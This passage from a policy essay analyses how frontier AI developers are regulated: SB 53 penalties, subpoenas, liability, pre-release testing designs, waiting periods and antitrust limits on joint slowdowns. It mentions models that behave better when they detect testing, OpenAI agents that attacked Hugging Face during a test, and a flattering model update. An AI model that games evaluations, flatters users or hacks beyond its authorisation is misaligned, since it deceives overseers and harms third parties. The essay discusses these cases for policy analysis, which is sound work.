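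OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company's complaint that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A developer that already pays for such safeguards gains if its rivals have to pay too. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the cost could shut out smaller developers, but he also thought the protections might be necessary. That risk is smaller while the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

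### Penalties and enforcement so far

The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million. OpenAI, with revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, took in that much about every 13 minutes, and Anthropic, with $16.8 billion, about every 8 minutes. Illinois's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation equals about 40 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The developer in the worked example would have to commit 1,600 violations at California's maximum before the penalties equaled its $1.6 billion gain.

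No penalty under SB 53 appears to be on public record as of early December 2026. The first prominent accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", a level at which its framework called for special safeguards against misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. But it conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

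If the law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, they have a reason to make vaguer ones. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a related complaint about "how low the floor SB 53 sets" is, since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it later.

When California sued OpenAI in November, the attorney general brought the case under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. That is far less than $1 million, but California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation. If a million people were counted this way, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

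Developers may also challenge disclosure laws in court. xAI has sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and seizes its trade secrets. The same arguments could threaten safety disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, published their training-data summaries instead of suing.

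### System cards and share prospectuses

A system card describes a new model's abilities, the tests its developer ran and the safeguards the developer added. Developers published system cards before any law required them to, and both SB 53 and SB 315 accept one as the report that must accompany a new model. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI only because the framework and the system card were both public. But a card usually appears with the finished model, after the company has decided to release it, and readers see only the tests the company chose to run and report.

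A share prospectus is written for investors, who can sue if it misstates or omits something important. Anthropic's 2026 filing warned of human extinction and of disasters too large for insurers to cover. A company has little reason to exaggerate a risk warning in a prospectus, whereas a warning in a public speech might make its product sound impressive. Including the warning does protect the company legally, because investors will then struggle to claim that it hid the danger.

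Investors still bought the shares. They were deciding whether Anthropic was a good investment, not whether its models were safe for everyone else.

### Subpoenas and resignations

Regulators can demand documents that a company would not publish voluntarily. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly wanted records about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic acknowledged that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

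The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power works best against false claims of safety, since a developer that honestly describes a dangerous model has not deceived anyone. The commission could still call the release unfair, but it would have to show more than a misleading statement.

A subpoena also does not guarantee useful answers. California accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI calls its response to the attack extensive and transparent, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

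Employees can reveal problems that no official knows to ask about. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

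Robinson's criticism deserves extra weight because he knew how the company produced the documents that outsiders rely on. But criticism of a company's culture is not evidence that a particular report was false, and former employees may be unable to publish the records that would show whether it was. Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff in October to leave frontier developers, but if many did, fewer people inside would be willing to report the next problem.

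### When candour becomes evidence

Speaking openly about danger can hurt a company in court. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that no industry has documented its own foreseeable risks as publicly as the AI industry has. Product liability cases often depend on whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the company knew about it, so developers that are more honest about risks create more evidence against themselves. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour.

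Lawyers for the public already use this evidence. A complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits quotes an amended prospectus that Anthropic had filed two days earlier. The complaint also quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime" there would be great companies.

VandeHei and Allen also give the developers' likely defence, that they warned people often and worked hard to prevent harm. The strength of this defence depends on what a developer did about the dangers it found. Its records can prove that it was careful if it fixed them, but they are evidence of negligence if it released the model unchanged.

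The greater worry is that a duty to disclose will lead companies to stop looking for problems. Applying the duty to every developer helps, because an honest company then no longer stands out, but it helps less if companies can decide what to test. American aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. States could offer developers similar protection for incident reports, while leaving victims free to prove the same facts from other records. Protecting those records too would encourage reporting, but it would take evidence away from the people who were harmed.

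### Whether a warning can replace a repair

California's SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer could publish an alarming assessment, follow its own framework and still release the model. The federal law that required warning labels on cigarettes also blocked some smokers' legal claims. SB 53 avoids this by stating that its duties add to those under other laws. A victim can therefore still argue that the developer should have fixed the model or held it back, although Congress could change this by overriding state law.

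*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good records can serve both the company and the public. American courts judge care by what is reasonable, even if a whole industry does less. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner careless for failing to provide a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a voluntary safety standard could help a court decide what an AI developer should have done. A developer that had followed the standard and kept records would find it easier to defend itself.

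Kierans and colleagues draw their evidence from other dangerous industries. Research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry suggested that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and help it obtain insurance. But before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear companies complied with formal procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. Kierans and colleagues therefore want records to show why a company accepted a risk, as well as which procedures it followed.

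The argument is convincing for a careful developer that faces a negligence rule. Under strict liability, the same records would not excuse it from paying damages, though they might still lower its insurance premium. A careless developer has more to lose than to gain from good records, so it is unlikely to keep them voluntarily. In aviation, another of the paper's examples, software developers have to document their work throughout, and the regulator does not certify an aircraft if the maker cannot meet its requirements.

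## Requiring tests or approval before release

An aircraft maker cannot sell a new design until it satisfies the regulator, however much the wait costs. Pre-release review would treat AI models in a similar way, with someone outside the company testing or approving a model before its release. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms are too large or too permanent for anyone to put right afterwards.
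2. Outsiders can detect the danger beforehand.
3. A rule that binds every developer removes the commercial penalty for caution.
4. So a release should depend on passing a test.

No court could compensate the victims of a pandemic that killed millions, and Shavell's conditions favour regulation over lawsuits for such risks. Courts can, however, award damages for bad medical advice. The irreversibility of some harms is therefore a much stronger argument for requiring tests for a short list of severe dangers than for requiring them for every fault a chatbot might have.

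A rule that applies to all developers removes part of the penalty for caution, and a pass mark can make caution profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that failing a test would delay a release and cost the developer $2 billion, and that $0.3 billion of extra safety work would raise its chance of passing from 60% to 90%. The work would save an expected $0.6 billion, so the developer would do it even if it protected only strangers. But the rule rewards only work that helps the developer pass, so developers will keep racing in areas the test doesn't cover.

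### What a test can show

The hardest part is detecting the danger before release. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, a tester who runs 10,000 independent trials has about a 1% chance of seeing it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in early 2025, so one conversation each would produce about 500 such failures a week. Attackers also search for failures deliberately, so random trials are a poor guide to misuse.

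American guidance asks for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers, like AI developers, can't test directly for failures that rare, so they calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts whose physics they understand. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a large model produces its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better in testing than after release. Users may also later find prompts or tools that draw out abilities the testers missed.

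Tests can show that a model is dangerous more reliably than they can show that it is safe, so it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. If regulators must prove danger, developers can sell models whose safety is uncertain. Requiring developers to prove safety instead might block every highly capable model today.

An imperfect test can still be worth having. Suppose that five of 100 models would each leave society $3 billion worse off, like the release in the first worked example. A test catches four of the five, preventing $12 billion of losses, but wrongly holds back ten of the other 95. If each mistaken delay costs $1 billion, the test is worth a net $2 billion, but if each costs $1.5 billion, it loses society $3 billion. Only four of the 14 models it stops are dangerous, so most of the developers who complain will be right. If one of the five could cause a disaster costing hundreds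 of billions of dollars, the possible loss would far exceed the cost of the mistaken delays.

### Designs from voluntary review to a ban

The main designs differ in how much they can force a developer to do:

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | The developer, once the National Security Agency has classified the model | Secret tests of hacking ability | The order imposes no penalty |
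| EU AI Act | The developer, but the European Commission can step in | The developer's own tests, and the Commission's if it runs any | Fines, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, with licensed auditors reporting to a federal centre | Audits twice a year | Fines for breaking specific duties, and court orders |
| Amodei's June 2026 proposal | The government | Outside tests for four dangers | The government blocks or reverses the release |
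| Waiting period on self-improvement | A law, with an agency able to lengthen the wait | A significant gain in capability | The developer can't yet use the model to improve later ones |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | A list of prohibited traits | Building the system is illegal |

#### Thirty days of voluntary access

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the weakest design. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, its developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. A model that could help design a biological virus but was poor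 at hacking would not be covered. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

A developer could thus still release a model after officials found a serious danger in it. The officials would at least have some time to warn hospitals and banks and to repair the government's own systems. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the order is voluntary but sets up a substantial system for testing models before release, which Congress could later make compulsory.

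Industry pressure shaped Trump's AI executive order. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the White House dropped an earlier version about two weeks before the signing, after companies complained of overregulation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the earlier version allowed up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

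Outsiders can't judge how well the review works because the government has kept the rules secret. In early August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but described none of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 9 September, 28 organisations signed a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asking Trump to release it. The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

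Hiding the test questions makes sense because developers could train models to pass them. That doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or what happens after a bad result.

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union imposes legal duties on developers but does not require them to get approval before release. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

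These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's third-quarter rate, 3% of a year's revenue would be $1.2 billion. The firm in the first worked example gains $1.6 billion from its harmful release, so a fine of that size would not be enough by itself to deter it, though losing the European market might be.

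Developers that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send a report on it to the European Commission's AI Office. The developer still decides what level of risk is acceptable and is the first to judge whether the model meets that standard. If the developer has published the model's weights, later intervention by the Commission would come too late.

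#### The draft Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan draft in the US House, would give outsiders far more access. Each large developer would have to hire an auditor licensed by a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The auditor would see unredacted records, could question staff, and would check at least twice a year whether the company is following its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Illinois's audit checks only whether the company is following its framework.

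Under the draft, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. This resembles the right-hand column of the first worked example. The comparison is right in principle, but an auditor would have to estimate figures that nobody can yet measure well.

If an auditor decides that an earlier favourable verdict no longer holds, it must tell the Center within seven days. The developer then has seven days to explain what it will do, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. If a breach of the auditing rules creates an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the company to the US attorney general.

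A bad audit result doesn't automatically stop a release, however. The fines are for breaches such as failing to hire an auditor, withholding access, misleading the Center or not following the company's own framework. Under the draft, later regulations would specify when a developer must correct a danger that an auditor has found. At the maximum fine of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last 1,600 days to cancel the $1.6 billion gain in the example, but the law would expire after three years, or 1,095 days, unless Congress renewed it. A court order to comply would therefore be a more serious threat than the fine.

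Obernolte and Trahan would also stop states from specifically regulating how companies develop models, including how they decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate deployed models and hear ordinary lawsuits. Amodei opposes most such limits, and Lotz quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that following the rules should not protect a company from liability.

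Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the draft dates from June 2026 and that a new Congress begins in January 2027 with Democrats in control of both houses. The draft's sponsors would then have to start again.

#### A power to block releases

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a threshold of computing power before its release. They would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers might work for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

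The proposal is unclear about who has the burden of proof. Amodei writes that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which requires the developer to prove that a model meets them. But his specific measures allow the government to act when a model presents "unacceptable risks", which seems to require the government to prove danger. With today's tests, these two rules could lead to opposite decisions about the same model.

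Lifland, for the AI Futures Project, thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the state of the science. The group still wants the government to have this power, because it trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. This comparison is sensible because a regulator would make mistakes but would not earn revenue from an unsafe release.

A company can impose the same restriction on itself. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for detecting misuse improve, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic decides when the pause ends. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Dario Amodei's proposals to put such limits into law.

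#### Limits on speed

Two forecasts suggest that making developers wait before they use a new model to build its successors, as Amodei proposed in November, would have a modest effect:

| Wait after each new model | Delay to the most advanced AI in the forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
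| 60–90 days | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, forecast superintelligence (ASI), while Lifland forecast AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The delays are longer than a single waiting period because each new model has its own. They are much shorter than the sum of all the waiting periods because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The agreement between the two forecasts is weak evidence because both use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

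Four months would be much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing could provide. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei's November plan amounts to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h when the driver should stop. But even a short delay is useful if somebody uses it well. The introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions improving biology lab security and alignment as uses for the time. Lifland would prefer a longer wait and also favours limits on the computing power that developers use for AI research, which would constrain them even when they were using older models.

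#### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

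A ban removes the need to show that a superintelligent model is safe, because no test result would make it legal. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular system had a prohibited trait. If the list of prohibited traits is too broad, it forbids useful models that already exist, which is the objection in Reason's title, and if it is too narrow, developers can build equally dangerous systems that fall outside it. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

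Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A test that developers may eventually pass offers too little protection for someone who thinks they can't yet build AI safely.

### What approval costs and prevents elsewhere

Drug regulation has the clearest record of both benefits and costs. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to clear thalidomide because she found the evidence inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, but fewer than 20 are known in the United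 States, where some doctors had received samples. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused, but she could withhold clearance because the company had not proved its case.

Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring proof that drugs are effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. According to Amodei, a drug candidate now typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European system.

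A later change allows a better estimate of the harm from delay. In 1992 companies began paying fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers and decide faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that earlier access saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. The loss was about 56,000 years, even assuming that the faster process caused all the harm from drugs that later proved unsafe. The gain came from doing the same review with more staff, so it supports paying for a well-staffed regulator rather than having none.

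Approval also misses dangers that appear only in wide use. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. Researchers led by an FDA scientist estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company help certify its own product. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the certification work on the plane. Boeing had made an automatic control system more powerful during development, and it later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Two crashes involving the system killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that leaving the system unfixed could lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but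 it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Flying is still extremely safe, and certification is one of several reasons.

The draft American bill has a similar weakness, because developers would choose and hire their own auditors. It requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry, and the Center must revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor approved prove inadequately protected. But the bill also makes auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity encourages frank reports, though it also removes one reason for auditors to be thorough.

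### The case for early release

Delaying a model's release can also cause deaths. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 10,000 lives a year. Holding it back for a 30-day review would lead to about 820 more deaths, so the review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by at least 0.08 percentage points. A seven-year review would have to lower it by 7 percentage points. The people who die because of a delay are hard to identify, so an official is more likely to be blamed for approving a bad model than for delaying a good one.

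Delay often does less harm than in this example, because patients can still use existing models and lose only what the new one adds. A short deadline also limits the harm. Thirty days is about 1% of the time a drug spends in review. A long review would suit AI poorly because a model may be obsolete within a year.

Some faults become clear only once people use a model, as happened with OpenAI's flattering update. Defenders also learn from a release, and delaying it means that flaws the new model could have found go unrepaired. Releasing in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, partly answers this objection, and the executive order also provides for trusted partners. But having 50 companies use a model to repair software would not show how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager. For such harms, a limited public trial with careful monitoring and a quick way to withdraw the model is probably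 better than a longer laboratory test.

Early rules can also lock the wrong tests into law. Amodei reports that when Anthropic wrote rigid requirements into its own safety framework, some that mattered little could take up most of the company's effort, while larger dangers weren't covered. A company can revise its policy in a month, but Congress usually can't change a law that quickly. An agency that can update its tests is more flexible than a law with fixed tests, and under the American draft, auditors would lose their licences if their methods became obsolete.

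### Who gains from the power to approve

A fixed testing cost favours large companies. A $20 million test would take 0.05% of the annual revenue of a developer earning $40 billion a year, but 40% for one earning $50 million. The American draft therefore requires audits only for developers with revenue above $500 million. But a small company can also train a dangerous model, which an exemption based on revenue would leave unaudited. Governments could protect competition and still check for danger by paying to test small developers' models.

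Governments could also misuse the power to block releases. An administration might delay a model from a company that had criticised it, or quickly approve one from a friend. In 2026 Anthropic quarrelled with the Department of War over safety protections and had to suspend two models because of a government order, so companies have reason to worry about depending on official favour. Amodei wants to limit the blocking power to the four dangers he names and add protection against favouritism. In his November essay, in a passage that Lifland quotes, he asks for a defined administrative process. A deadline, written reasons and an appeal to a court would help, but secret tests make all of these less effective because a judge needs to see the evidence.

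A country can require tests of any model that companies sell there, wherever they built it, as the EU does, but it can't easily stop its residents from downloading weights from a foreign website. Delays could also shrink American developers' lead over China's, which Amodei estimates in Parekh is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A delay of 126 days would use up roughly a third to two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers did not slow down as well. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as restricting its access to advanced chips. Their argument supports a wait of a few weeks or months, but not a pause of several years.

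A rule that covers only release also doesn't cover what happens inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so even a perfect inspection on launch day would have come too late. Such a rule might even increase the risk if a developer that can't sell its strongest model uses it to build a stronger one. The American draft covers internal use for this reason. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases, and by November he wanted it to be able to block internal training and use too. To enforce rules on internal work, officials would need to inspect what companies guard closely, and one security failure at the agency could expose every developer's secrets.

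### When developers agree to slow down together

Developers might avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a common pace, but competition law makes that risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually treat agreements between rivals to limit output as illegal without considering any benefits. Companies can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

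Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public and left that judgement to Congress. Developers who agreed to postpone releasing their models because competition made AI dangerous would be making a very similar argument. They could reply that they were restraining a hazard to outsiders rather than the price of a service, but they could not count on winning.

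Courts have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to hold back technology. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back smog-reducing equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. These companies slowed down together, and the public breathed dirtier air. An agreement between AI developers could likewise delay safety improvements along with dangerous capabilities.

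Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Companies can generally share safety research or lobby together for a law. They can also develop common safety standards, as the signatories of the White House Accord plan to do, if they don't use the standards to shut out competitors. Merely copying a rival's pause is not an agreement, though private talks beforehand could make it look like one.

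Congress could exempt a defined agreement to slow down from competition law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against competition claims when they take part in certain agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Congress could also set the pace of releases by law, so that a developer that had to wait 60 days would be following a statute and would not need an agreement with its rivals.
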